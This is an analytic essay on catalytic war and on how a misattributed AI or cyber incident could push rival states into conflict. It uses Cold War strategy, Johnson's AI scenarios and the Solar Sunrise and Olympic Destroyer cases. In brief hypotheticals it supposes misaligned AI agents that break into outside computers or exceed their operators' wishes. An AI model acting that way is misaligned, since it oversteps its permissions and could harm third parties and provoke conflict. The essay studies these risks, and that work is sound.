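# AI incidents blamed on the wrong state and the risk that they start a war

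## What catalytic war is and how a misattributed AI incident could cause it

A catalytic war is a war between two powers that a third party sets off. The term is from Cold War nuclear strategy, where the third party was usually a small or new nuclear power and the two powers at war were the United States and the Soviet Union. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction without being changed by it. The instigator of a catalytic war would likewise come through unscathed, as the nuclear strategy scholar James Johnson explained in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

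AI systems raise a similar worry. An AI agent, a system that takes many actions by itself towards a goal, can run commands on other people's computers. A government that finds one inside its power grid or military networks will want to know who sent it. The agent may have malfunctioned, pursued a harmless assignment in ways its operator would have forbidden, or been used by a criminal group. If the victim wrongly blames a rival government and strikes back, the rival comes under attack for something it never ordered and must decide how to respond. By 1960, strategists had thought through much of this sequence with bombs and radar instead of software, and many doubted that it would end in war.

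### The Cold War idea and the doubts about it

In his essay *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards*, Herman Kahn (1960), then a strategist at the RAND Corporation, defined catalytic war as a war between the two major powers that a third party deliberately starts for its own reasons. In the version he heard most often, a country that ranks third, fourth or fifth in the world arranges for the top two to destroy each other and so moves up two places. Kahn listed five ways a nuclear war might begin and ranked them by his own rough sense of their probability. He put catalytic war last, after accident, brinkmanship that goes wrong, deliberate calculation and the gradual growth of a smaller conflict, in that order.

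Kahn gave two reasons why this seemed implausible. The scheme would put the country that tried it in so much danger that it is hard to picture a government deciding on it and carrying it out. More important, he thought, Washington and Moscow would probably build slow-reacting forces "with a lot of stops in them", so that a single provocation could not lead straight to all-out war. He still thought a third party with enough capability and persistence might succeed.

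He took a different variant more seriously, in which a desperate country believes that only a bigger war can save it. India, losing to China, might try by any available method to bring about an American strike on China and Russia. Or a hard-pressed China might tell Moscow that it was going to attack the United States the next day, and that the Russians might as well join in because the Americans would hit them regardless. Nobody in the Chinese example is deceived about who did what, so catalytic war in Kahn's sense does not require false blame. He even suggested a wider definition, under which any country that embroils larger ones counts as a catalyst and the First World War, set off by Serbia and Austria, was a catalytic war. (A neighbouring usage survives in the study of nuclear forces, where a "catalytic" posture is one that a small nuclear state adopts in order to draw a powerful patron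 into a crisis on its side.)

A small literature on the idea followed. Kobe (1962) devoted a journal article to it, *A theory of catalytic war*, and Henry Rowen wrote a chapter on it for the 1985 volume *Hawks, Doves, and Owls*, which The New York Review of Books described as the report of a Harvard project on avoiding nuclear war. Doubts about the idea also persisted. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argued that AI makes such a war easier to bring about, but first acknowledged that many people had considered the concept unworkable.

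*Meteors, Mischief, and War*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1960), gives what is probably the best general account of why a provocation might fail to start a war. Schelling wrote that wars are caused by decisions, not accidents. A stray missile, a false alarm or a piece of third-party mischief matters only if it leads some government to choose war, and a government will make that choice on poor evidence only if it thinks it is too dangerous to wait. The danger therefore depends entirely on the advantage of striking first. If a country loses nothing by striking an hour later than its enemy, it can use the hour to find out what happened. Schelling concluded that forces able to survive an attack, such as missiles in submarines or hardened silos, let a government check the origin of an explosion before it acts, whereas forces that must get off the ground within minutes of a warning do not.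 Forces that can survive an attack also give the enemy less reason to panic, because it knows that the government can wait.

Kahn's "stops" and Schelling's survivable forces both imply that an attempt to provoke a catalytic war fails if the victim has time and uses it. In a RAND memorandum on escalation written after the Cuban missile crisis, Bernard Brodie argued from temperament that accidental war was possible but less probable than some people supposed, citing how quickly Moscow had backed down over Cuba. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* applies Schelling's distinction to the present, arguing that governments are unlikely to hand the launch decision to a machine but that arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed make a human decision for war more likely.

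### Where an AI incident fits

Strategists distinguish catalytic war from two other kinds of unintended conflict. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) defines accidental escalation as an escalatory act that a state commits unintentionally, because of machine failure, human error or incomplete control of its own forces. Inadvertent escalation starts with an act that the state intended, but that crossed a red line it did not know was there. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* lists catalytic escalation as a third unintentional kind, though it is unintentional only for the two countries that end up fighting, since the catalyst intended it.

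Kahn and Johnson both describe a third party that acts on purpose. A malfunctioning or misaligned AI system may attack without any person intending an attack, let alone a war, so calling the result a catalytic war extends the term. The argument for extending it is that the two governments are in much the same position either way: one has suffered real damage, the other did not order it, and the cause lies outside both.

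The extension also changes how far the old doubts apply. Kahn's point about the risk to the provocateur no longer holds, because fear of retaliation cannot deter a software fault. His point about slow-reacting forces still holds, but it concerned the decision to start an all-out nuclear war. A government that blames a rival for a cyberattack would more likely begin with a counterattack on computers or a limited air strike, and those decisions may not go through as many checks. However, a human provocateur can wait for the worst week of a crisis and plant evidence against the chosen enemy, while a malfunction would coincide with a crisis or point to the wrong country only by chance.

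The trigger could be a malfunction, a misaligned action or a third-party attack. In a malfunction, the system fails at its task, as when a program meant to defend a network mistakes a foreign hospital's server for a hostile one and disables it. In a misaligned action, the system may work competently, but it does something its developer or operator did not want and would have forbidden, such as breaking into an outside computer to get data it needs. In a third-party attack, a person outside both governments uses AI as a tool. Only a third-party attack involves a human who means harm, and even that person may want money rather than war. A true catalyst in Kahn's sense uses AI to attack one state in order to make it fight another, and such attacks are a small part of the possible triggers.

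### How blame goes wrong

Attribution, the work of establishing who is responsible for an attack, has several levels, and evidence that is strong at one level may be worthless at the next. Investigators first identify which computers sent the commands, where they are and who owns them. Network records can often show this, but intruders commonly work through computers they have rented or broken into, so the last machine on the trail may belong to a bystander. Investigators then use tools, habits, working hours and payments to identify the person or system that operated the machines. If the operator was an AI agent, they may find no one at a keyboard, only an account, some instructions and whoever wrote them. The top level is whether any government ordered the act, paid for it, knowingly allowed it or knew nothing about it. Network logs seldom settle that, so the evidence has to come from intelligence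 on the state's internal communications or from what the state chooses to disclose.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that a nuclear attacker cannot expect to stay hidden, because satellites detect launches and laboratories analyse nuclear debris, but warns that AI might lead to weapons whose origin is very difficult to trace. Attackers' habits and methods could also become poor guides to their identity. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that an AI agent released without safeguards could draw on the methods of rogue states, such as the cyber intrusions and cryptocurrency North Korea used to steal billions. An analyst who identifies attackers by their methods would then see signs of a state's involvement even though no state was involved. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) list attribution among the problems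 that could make a loss of control over AI hard to detect and contain during a conflict, though they regard this part of their analysis as the most speculative.

In the simplest kind of misattribution, the victim mistakes where an attack came from and accuses a country with no connection to it. Schelling found an example in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*. In his retelling, Egypt bombs Washington and the Americans retaliate against Russia, which people in Australia later think was a mistake. This kind of error is a failure to identify the machine or operator behind the attack, and better forensic work can correct it.

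It is harder to correct the error when an attack did come from the rival's territory, or from a company based there, but no official decided to launch it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which a robotics company shoots down foreign spy drones over its facilities and then, without permission, attacks drone bases inside the foreign country. The company's own government is furious and sends in the police. But the attacked country has evidence pointing to its rival, and each further trace its investigators confirm makes the accusation look stronger. The rival government holds most of the information that would clear it.

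The scenario later includes a real attempt to catalyze a war. Fearing arrest, the executives secretly launch a cyberattack on their own government, partly to make it more willing to fight the foreign adversary. The government correctly traces the attack to the company, so the attack does not lead to the war they wanted. The outcome is still ruinous, because the authorities use military force against the company and fighting spreads between robotics firms and governments elsewhere.

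The remaining error concerns systems that the accused government does own. Suppose that a navy's autonomous vessel fires on a foreign ship, or that an intelligence agency's hacking agent goes far beyond its target. Investigators may correctly identify the machine, its operator and the government responsible for it, but wrongly conclude that someone intended the attack. Horowitz and colleagues raise this possibility for uncrewed vehicles carrying nuclear weapons, which could slip out of their owners' control or be hacked. In their terms this is accidental escalation, and it involves no third party unless someone hacked the vehicle. It belongs with the other two errors because the victim again believes that a government chose an attack it did not choose. To correct the error, the accused state has to admit that its own weapon attacked someone by mistake and persuade the victim to believe an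 excuse that a guilty state would also offer.

### The chain from incident to war

For any of these errors to produce a war, several things have to happen in order. The victim blames a state that did not decide on the attack. The victim then strikes that state with force. And the state it has struck answers with force before anyone corrects the mistake. The probability that an incident leads all the way to an exchange of blows is the product

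$$P(\text{blame}) \times P(\text{strike} \mid \text{blame}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{blame and strike}),$$

where the vertical bar means "given that". Each factor is the chance of one step once the earlier steps have happened. Kempkey and colleagues use the same kind of model for a related question, how a smaller war might grow into a war between great powers. They multiply the rate of smaller wars by the chance that great powers get involved on opposing sides, by the chance of escalation, and by the chance that efforts to calm things down fail. They do not offer their models as precise estimates. The purpose is to find out which factors matter most.

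The numbers below are invented to illustrate how the chain behaves. No evidence supports any particular value.

| Step (invented probabilities) | Calm times | In a crisis | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim blames a state that did not decide on the attack | 0.05 | 0.3 | 6 times |
| The victim strikes that state | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10 times |
| The state answers before the error comes to light | 0.10 | 0.3 | 3 times |
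| All three steps | 0.0001 | 0.018 | 180 times |

In calm times one incident in 10,000 goes all the way. In a crisis it is about one in 56. No single step became more than ten times as likely, but the increases multiply, and 6 × 10 × 3 is 180. Under these assumptions one incident in the middle of a crisis carries as much risk as 180 identical incidents in quiet years. A long record of incidents that came to nothing is therefore weaker comfort than it looks if nearly all of them happened in quiet periods. (Horowitz and colleagues write that accidents between states have often raised tensions without leading to escalation.)

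The factors are correlated because tension between the two countries affects all of them. It makes the victim readier to suspect its rival and to use force, and it makes both sides feel they have less time. Johnson notes that leaders in a crisis, already inclined to assume the worst, would probably be less rigorous about establishing who was behind a cyberattack. It is therefore a mistake to estimate each factor as an average over all circumstances and then multiply the averages.

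To see the size of that mistake with the same invented numbers, suppose that one incident in ten happens during a crisis. The average chances of false blame, a strike and retaliation are then 0.075, 0.038 and 0.12, and their product is about 0.00034. The correct figure is the weighted average of the total risk in each setting, 0.0001 outside a crisis and 0.018 during one, which is about 0.0019. Multiplying the averages therefore understates the risk by a factor of more than five, because the incidents that get through each step are more likely to have happened during a crisis. Crises account for one in ten of all incidents, but four in ten of those that lead to false blame and about 95 per cent of those that lead to retaliation.

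Timing also matters because the victim may respond before the investigation finishes. Correcting the error before the victim strikes stops the escalation, because nobody has yet used force on a government's orders. Correcting it afterwards helps much less. By then the accused state has suffered a real attack and correctly blames the victim for it. An apology would have to stop the escalation, which a forensic report could have done a few days earlier. Schelling's argument applies here too, since whatever makes it safe to wait gives the investigation time to finish.

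The chain stops at the second blow, and many exchanges of force would end there. Adding a factor for failed de-escalation, as Kempkey and colleagues do, would lower both totals. Nobody can fill in the real values either. Kahn said that nobody could realistically estimate the probability of accidental nuclear war, but that it would be hard to persuade him it was above one in ten a year, and that even one in a hundred would be unsatisfactory.

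It also omits a route that Kahn described, in which a war starts before the victim has blamed anyone. In his example, an American submarine accidentally fires missiles at the United States, and its commander warns Washington before they land. The Soviets see explosions on American soil. Even if they are sure that no Soviet submarine was responsible, they may fear that Washington will not wait to find that out, and so attack first. The Americans cannot be certain what Moscow has seen or concluded, so they come under pressure to attack before the Soviets do. An AI incident could put a rival in the Soviets' position. A government that sees its adversary's power grid fail and expects to be blamed has reason to act before it is accused.

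## James Johnson's case that AI makes catalytic nuclear war easier

In a 2021 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, Johnson argued that a third party could now set off a nuclear war without owning a nuclear weapon. Others had returned to the Cold War idea of catalytic nuclear war before him. Peter Hayes approached it through nuclear terrorism in the Nautilus Institute's *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2018), whereas Johnson thought that a terrorist might not need a nuclear weapon.

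Johnson begins by widening the definition of catalytic nuclear war. Kobe defines it as a third party attacking one of two nuclear powers, which blames the other and retaliates. Johnson adds a variant from the strategist Fred Iklé, in which the third party only simulates an attack, for instance with a false alert, and a government that believes it is about to be hit fires first. He also counts anything an outsider does to enlarge a conflict that has already begun. Much of his later argument depends on this wider definition, under which the third party may only need to deceive a government convincingly instead of doing real damage and escaping blame for it.

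### The obstacles that Johnson thinks have weakened

Iklé, like Kahn, thought the scheme too dangerous for a small nuclear power to try. Johnson replies that a terrorist group with apocalyptic aims may not care about the danger. That is fair, but it doesn't apply to most of the people who might have the skills, since criminals and insurgents usually want to survive. Johnson says his subject is means, not motives, and admits in his notes that his scenarios need further assumptions to explain why anyone would expect to benefit from a nuclear war.

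During the Cold War, a third party trying to start a catalytic nuclear war also needed a nuclear weapon. Johnson accepts the expert view that terrorists are extremely unlikely to steal or build one, but he argues that cyber tools, drones and AI-generated forgeries now offer a cheap way to get two countries to hurt each other.

Johnson spends most of the article on a different obstacle, the systems for warning and communication. Better early warning and better contact between Washington and Moscow had made it harder for an outsider to provoke a war between them, but he thinks several developments are undoing this protection. Modern command systems collect more data than their staff can check. Automation may lead operators to trust a warning that they should question. Forged recordings and images are getting more convincing and cheaper to make. There are also more pairs of nuclear rivals now,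 such as India and Pakistan, and some are close neighbours with weak arrangements for calming a crisis. Time is short even in the best-equipped system. According to open sources Johnson cites, operators at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles, have less than three minutes to assess the first signs of an attack.

Johnson's best evidence comes from psychology experiments, which have shown that people read ambiguous information as support for what they already believe and lean too heavily on automated advice. He also cites two historical cases. During the Suez crisis of 1956, officials may have seen a pattern of hostile behaviour in events that were unrelated and partly unconfirmed. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States took seriously a false report of an imminent Soviet attack. These cases support his claim that leaders misread events when they are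 frightened, but they are weak support for the claim that misreading leads to war, because neither crisis ended in a nuclear strike.

### Forgery and interference

Johnson illustrates the danger with four fictional scenarios. In all of them, he assumes that two nuclear-armed rivals are already in a crisis, that each lacks information about the other, and that the operations he describes are technically feasible or soon will be.

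| Johnson's scenario | What the outsider does | What a government wrongly concludes |
|---|---|---|
| False-flag cyber operation | Deceives two rival states at the same time and hides its own part | The other state is responsible and about to attack |
| "Cyber-terrorism" against early warning | Fills social media and public imagery sites with false evidence that one state's mobile nuclear launchers are on the move | That state is preparing to strike |
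| Drone swarm | An insurgent group backed by one state flies small surveillance drones over the rival's territory | The backer is planning an attack |
| Deepfake | Hackers hired by one state plant a fake video of a second state's commanders plotting a first strike in a third state's intelligence system | The second state is about to strike |

In the second scenario, the outsider posts fake pictures on the internet. Nobody touches a radar or a satellite, although the scenario's title refers to an attack on early-warning systems. The deepfake scenario also relies on false information, though the hackers need some way to get the video to the right analysts. In the drone scenario, the drones are real, and the victim mainly misreads their backer's intentions. Only the false-flag scenario might involve tampering with official data, and Johnson doesn't specify the method.

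Elsewhere in the article, Johnson puts more emphasis on direct interference, and calls cyber operations against early-warning satellites and radars central to his concerns. An outsider might block the data that reaches commanders, or falsify it so that they think they are under attack. He cites a warning, from a 2009 study for an international disarmament commission, that terrorists might break into command systems and even launch a weapon. In his notes, he concedes that an attack on nuclear command systems takes a high level of expertise that opportunistic or less sophisticated groups lack, and that outsiders are highly unlikely to be able to send a submarine a false launch order. He expects AI to make such attacks easier, mainly by helping attackers distort information.

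The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) judged that most nuclear-armed states have some ability to penetrate a rival's nuclear command systems, but it similarly emphasized the difficulty of gaining covert control over them, which it said "cannot be overstated". That assessment predates AI agents that can carry out much of an intrusion by themselves, so it may underestimate what a skilled group could do now. But Johnson gives no example of an outsider getting into a nuclear warning system, so this part of his argument remains hypothetical.

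Forgery has more real precedents. In 2017 someone sent fake mobile and social media alerts telling American military personnel to evacuate South Korea. The same year a false story spread on Russian social media that an American bomber had dropped a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania. More recently, the Islamabad researcher Muhammad Ali Baig reported, someone imitated the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to try to get information from his counterparts. The hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics planted evidence against the wrong country. Forgers can evidently produce this material and aim it at senior officials, but these cases don't show that it would move a government to use force. Johnson himself writes in a note that a false story is relatively easy to circulate but has a low probability of making war more likely, because the source may lack credibility,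 the timing may be wrong or somebody may spot the fake.

### The fake Israeli threat of 2016

One forgery did draw a nuclear threat from Pakistan. On 20 December 2016 a website called AWD News published an article in which Israel's defence minister promised to destroy Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent ground troops to Syria. According to The Irish Times' *Fake news story prompts Pakistan to issue nuclear threat*, the headline was full of errors and another article on the site claimed Clinton was staging a military coup against Trump. The fake story also attributed the threat to Moshe Yaalon, although Avigdor Lieberman had replaced him as defence minister.

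Three days later Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that his Israeli counterpart had threatened nuclear retaliation over a presumed Pakistani role in Syria. He added, "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too." Israel's defence ministry responded with two posts, one denying that Yaalon had made the statement and the other calling the reports entirely false. St. Louis Jewish Light's *Fake news report leads to Pakistan nuclear threat against Israel* (2016) recounted that Asif posted a more conciliatory message on 25 December. NDTV quoted him as saying that Pakistan wished to coexist in peace, in its region and beyond.

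Johnson opened his Modern War Institute article with this story, and in his journal article he used it to show how much damage false information could do. There he described it as a tit-for-tat exchange of incendiary rhetoric, which is too strong, because the Israeli side only issued denials.

In this episode, a minister in a nuclear-armed government mistook a crude forgery for a real threat and answered it in public, apparently without noticing that it named the wrong man. This shows that a forger can bring about the first step, in which a government blames a rival for something the rival did not do, with almost no effort or money.

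It proves much less about the steps after that. Asif only made a statement in response to a reported statement. Nobody had attacked Pakistan, and the supposed threat applied only if Pakistan sent troops to Syria, so he was under no pressure to act immediately. The correction was also unusually simple because Israel, despite having no diplomatic relations with Pakistan, could deny the story in the same public place where Asif had repeated it. The quick correction is therefore not very reassuring. The two countries were not in a crisis with each other, and a false accusation is least likely to escalate under those conditions.

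The Asif case is also not good evidence about AI. A badly written web page was enough to fool him, so a better forgery would have made no difference at that stage. AI might matter more when the accused government tries to clear itself. Israel could easily disown a clumsy article, but it would have had more trouble disowning a convincing recording of its own minister. A false story can also be easier to find than its corrections. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers, described what happened when a reader searched for a false story that the United States had moved nuclear weapons from Turkey to Romania. The false story came up first, and copies of it well outnumbered the denials further down.

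### The provocateur's smaller part in the later versions

In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, Johnson (2021) turned to conflicts that grow without anyone planning it, and most of his later work is about such conflicts too. His book *AI and the Bomb* (Johnson, 2023) still has a chapter on catalytic war, where he calls it a new "Nth country problem", after the Cold War name for the danger posed by each additional nuclear state. According to the review in Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), he now extends that danger to non-nuclear states and non-state groups, because any of them might use AI to turn other countries' arsenals against each other.

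The book opens, though, with a "flash war" that hardly requires a provocateur. Johnson had already told a detailed version of the story in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022). At 06:30 one day in 2025, a Taiwanese coast guard boat collides with a Chinese uncrewed vessel and sinks it. Deepfakes and false-flag operations by unnamed parties inflame the dispute. Washington and Beijing each rely on an AI system that recommends responses, and each system treats the other side's precautions as preparations for an attack. By 07:55 the American system is recommending a limited nuclear strike. Political leaders authorise the exchange, and afterwards nobody can reconstruct why the systems gave that advice.

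By April 2025, Johnson's scenarios no longer involved a third party. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025), a policy note for a commission set up by the Dutch government, describes two imaginary wars over Taiwan in which rivals escalate accidentally and inadvertently. One begins with another collision at sea and reaches a limited nuclear exchange within 48 hours, as Chinese and Taiwanese AI systems each interpret the other's moves as aggression. (Johnson does not explain who exchanges nuclear weapons with China, since Taiwan has none.) In the other, China has already invaded. The AI on an American warship mistakes a reconnaissance flight of Chinese drones for an attack and destroys several of them. A Chinese system then recommends a limited nuclear demonstration, which goes ahead before the human operators fully understand what is happening. The warship's error is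 still relevant to misattribution, because China mistakes a machine's error for a deliberate American decision.

His recommendations changed along with the scenarios. In 2021 he wanted governments to protect nuclear command systems against intrusion, improve launch procedures and authentication codes, and limit the consequences of errors by training staff, checking threats against independent sources and exchanging data after accidents. He also suggested taking missiles off high alert, storing warheads separately, promising not to use nuclear weapons first, and sharing intelligence to reduce the risk from non-state groups. He doubted that a ban on hacking nuclear command systems would help much, because it would do little to stop outsiders. At a seminar on the book, summarised in NTI's *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence*, he called for more dialogue between governments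 and possible arms control agreements, and said that AI could itself reduce human error. The 2025 note concentrates on military AI and recommends international safety standards, limits on full autonomy in nuclear operations, several human confirmations before any high-stakes action, and joint exercises.

The older list fits a catalytic war better. Requiring several people to confirm is a good safeguard against a faulty machine, but it adds little if they have all seen the same forged video. An independent source might expose the forgery, and taking missiles off high alert would give officials time to consult one.

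### Human control of the launch decision

Many critics of this literature reply that leaders will never let a machine decide on nuclear war. AI Frontiers published this argument in June 2026. An AI system making this decision would have to withstand enemy attempts to manipulate its inputs, and nobody has data from a nuclear war to train it on. A US defence law for 2025 calls for a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have authority to start a nuclear launch. Above all, politicians do not give up their most important power. Militaries do not seem to want this either. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces found none for using AI in nuclear decisions.

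Johnson agrees with most of this. In 2022 he wrote that AI was unlikely to change nuclear command and control much, and that experts and nuclear-armed states broadly agreed on keeping launch decisions away from machines. AI Frontiers quotes his sentence on command and control to support its case. But Johnson thinks the consensus is fragile and might not survive if governments came to believe that the faster side would win.

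The reply is strong against fears of automated launch, and it makes the ending of Johnson's second Taiwan war hard to believe. It is much weaker against the 2021 argument, in which people make the decisions using false information. A president who keeps control of the decision may still get the wrong facts from advisers. AI Frontiers accepts this point in discussing misperception, noting that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat* summarises a similar warning by Erin Dumbacher in Foreign Affairs that convincing fakes combined with automated warning systems could lead leaders into a fatal mistake. The victim could also strike first with conventional weapons, and militaries do use AI heavily in conventional war. AI Frontiers describes both sides using it to find targets in the 2026 war between the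 United States and Iran.

Human control still gives some protection against deception, because a person can doubt a report, wait for another one or telephone the rival. Johnson acknowledges in his notes that the accused state might reassure the other through a back channel. How much this protection helps depends on how long a government has to check the evidence. Most of the forgeries that almost anyone can make, such as a video of generals plotting or pictures of launchers leaving their bases, concern an attack that has not begun, so a government can usually take some hours to check them. A false signal of missiles in flight leaves far less time. AI Frontiers puts the traditional window for verifying an attack and choosing a response at 15 to 30 minutes, and says that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons cut it to under ten. But to fake that signal, an outsider would probably have to interfere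 with the warning system itself, and this is the capability for which Johnson has the least evidence.

A crisis could close that gap if leaders became so afraid of a first strike that they would not wait even a few hours. Johnson thinks they might, and his psychological evidence makes this plausible, but he has no case in which deceived leaders ordered an attack on a nuclear rival. He ends the 2021 article by proposing wargames to test whether the pressures he describes affect decisions to escalate.

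## Two misread cyberattacks before AI agents: Solar Sunrise and Olympic Destroyer

Johnson's scenarios are invented, but two real intrusions looked like the work of the wrong country. In 1998 Pentagon officials wondered whether Iraq was breaking into American military computers, but the intruders were teenagers. In 2018 hackers sabotaged the Winter Olympics with software they had altered to look North Korean. Neither case involved an AI agent, and neither led to a military response.

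### Solar Sunrise

Iraq expelled American weapons inspectors in October 1997, and in January 1998 it closed three sites to inspection. By 6 February the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Gulf. Military intervention seemed imminent, according to the National Security Archive (2023), a research institute that publishes declassified American records.

At the start of that week, analysts at an Air Force monitoring centre in Texas noticed a run of break-ins. They saw hundreds of suspicious entries a day, but these break-ins followed a pattern, according to a 1998 Irish Times report, *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*. The intruders seemed to come from Harvard and then from universities in Utah and Texas, and they always exploited the same flaw in Solaris, an operating system common on military networks. On 3 February the Air Force alerted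 the FBI, and the two agencies began a joint investigation, code-named Solar Sunrise.

The intruders got into at least 11 military systems. None held classified data, but George Tenet, the CIA director, later told senators that the intruders had reached the logistics, administration and accounting systems the military needs to deploy its forces. An enemy hoping to slow the build-up in the Gulf might have chosen the same targets. Investigators then traced the intrusions through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. The trail also ran through Germany, France, Israel and Taiwan, but the United States was not preparing to bomb any of those countries.

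Iraq seems to have been a serious suspect for two or three weeks but was never officially blamed. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told President Clinton early on that the intrusions might be the first shots of a cyber war, perhaps by Iraq. The Register later wrote that Hamre and other officials "became convinced" of this, which is probably too strong. Kozaryn (1998), in *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, quoted Hamre as saying that after about a week officials were convinced it was "probably hackers", but could not be sure because of the overseas element. Hamre said this after the case had been solved, when it suited him to have been right. But the FBI was also cautious at the time. In *SOLAR SUNRISE COMPUTER INTRUSION* (1998), a memo sent to its field offices on 18 February, it wrote that the scale and timing of the intrusions had raised major concerns at the Defense Department, but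 it named no country.

Hamre's comments in a Frontline interview, *john hamre* (2003), help to explain the suspicion. He said that the wider political situation is an important indication of whether a country is under attack. This is usually sensible, because a state on the edge of war has more reason to attack, but in February 1998 the political situation was the main reason to suspect the wrong country. Pentagon officials had made the opposite mistake eight months earlier, in an exercise called Eligible Receiver. A team from the National Security Agency played the attackers, and Hamre recalled that for the first three days none of the defenders believed they were under cyberattack.

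An Air Force agent described the search for the intruders in a statement for the Israeli police dated 29 March 1998, which the Air Force Office of Special Investigations (2015) later released. On 6 February investigators began installing network monitors, which record traffic. They also checked old logs and found that on the evening of 4 February an intruder at Andrews Air Force Base had transferred a file of captured network data using an address at Sonic, a small Californian internet provider. Sonic gave its customers a new address each time they dialled in, but only one connection was active at the time of the transfer, and Sonic's owner knew whose it was. The FBI used Sonic's records to identify two suspects, and on 19 February Sonic recorded a six-hour online conversation between one of them and someone else.

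The key log entry therefore existed within days of the first alarm, but the investigators needed three weeks to find it, follow it up and gather enough evidence for a search. They needed a court order to trace the intruders past the nearest provider, and they sought nine such orders. Meanwhile, they kept the intruders out of new systems and steered them towards systems that had already been broken into, where little of value was left to take.

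On 25 February, 22 days after the Air Force had alerted the FBI, agents searched the homes of two California teenagers. According to a memo that the FBI (1998) prepared for the National Security Council, both confessed in front of their parents and gave information about an accomplice in Israel.

The trail in Israel led through several innocent parties. The intruder kept downloading a software patch from a public archive, and the archive's records showed that two computers at Netvision, an Israeli internet provider, had downloaded the same file on 3 February. A Netvision administrator suspected a local school. The school traced its own break-in to a student's account, and the student said he had given the account to someone he knew by a nickname from an online chat channel. That person was Ehud Tenenbaum, a teenager who called himself "The Analyzer". He seems to have wanted the credit. In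 March an Israeli reporter interviewed a man who confessed to the intrusions and supplied passwords for Air Force systems, which the Air Force agent found were genuine.

Washington could safely wait in this case. The intruders had done little damage, and each day of watching produced more evidence. Iraq could not disarm the United States in the meantime, so Schelling's condition for safe waiting held. Officials also had an ordinary explanation to consider, since amateurs tried to get into their networks every day. Because this was a criminal investigation, the FBI also needed evidence that would satisfy a judge.

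The investigators were also lucky. The owner of another Californian provider called the intruders "very sloppy" (Lemos, 1998, *How the FBI tracked down alleged Pentagon hackers*). All three intruders lived in the United States or in a friendly country whose police cooperated. The timing was fortunate too, because the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, reached an agreement with Baghdad on inspections on 23 February, and the threatened air strikes did not happen that month. If the talks had failed a week earlier, American commanders might have gone to war while still unsure whether Iraq was inside their logistics computers, and that doubt could have affected what they chose to bomb.

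### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, a couple of hours before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, computers supporting the Games began to fail. Monitors and Wi-Fi went down, and visitors could not print their tickets. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky examined a server at one ski resort and found that the attack had disabled the lifts and gates there. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* describes the program responsible as a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It stole passwords from each computer it reached and used them to get into the next. Its "wiper" component destroyed files on shared drives for an hour and then left the machine unable to restart.

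Security companies and the press soon linked the attack to several countries. On 12 February the Israeli company Intezer announced links to Chinese groups. Press articles suggested Russia. Recorded Future blamed nobody, but found code that resembled the work of Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. In the company's *False Flags From Olympic Destroyer*, one of its researchers recalled that the team quickly suspected a false flag after also finding Chinese code in the malware.

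Several clues pointed to North Korea. The wiper erased files almost the same way as a Lazarus tool, and one file had a name similar to those from a 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, in which the thieves used Lazarus tools. Lazarus and the Olympic attackers also both locked parts of their software with a password, though the Olympic attackers used "123" and Lazarus used passwords of more than 30 characters.

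The strongest clue was a hidden record called the Rich header. When Microsoft's standard tools turn source code into a finished program, they write this record near the start of the file. It lists which tools made the program's parts, which versions they were and how many parts each one made. Microsoft has never documented the record and most programmers don't know it exists, so analysts can sometimes use it as a fingerprint. The Rich header in the Olympic wiper was identical to the one in a Lazarus program and matched no other file known to Kaspersky.

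Kaspersky's analysts then checked the list against the program itself. According to the list, the attackers had built the wiper with Visual Studio 6, a set of tools from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when those tools came out, and it began with code that only the 2010 version of Visual Studio produces. When the analysts rebuilt the wiper's code with the 2010 tools, they got a completely different list. For example, the original list recorded three parts written in C++, and the new one recorded fourteen. The analysts concluded that someone had copied the list from a Lazarus program into the wiper.

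Kaspersky also found a version of the wiper that the attackers had apparently forgotten to disguise, with a Rich header that looked genuine. This version shut computers down immediately instead of waiting an hour. If its timestamp is accurate, the attackers built it at 10:42 GMT on the day of the ceremony, less than two hours after the attack on the resort hotels began. Kaspersky thinks they were in a hurry.

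Kaspersky has an obvious interest in who is blamed for a Russian operation, and it dismissed the early American accusations against Russia as rumours. But its proof of the forgery doesn't depend on its honesty, because anyone with the file can repeat the comparison. The proof shows that somebody wanted the wiper to look like North Korean work, but it doesn't show who. Kaspersky even considered whether Lazarus itself might have planted a sophisticated false flag that would be hard to discover and even harder to expose as a forgery. It found this unlikely, because such an elaborate plan could easily go wrong and Lazarus had no rational motive for the attack.

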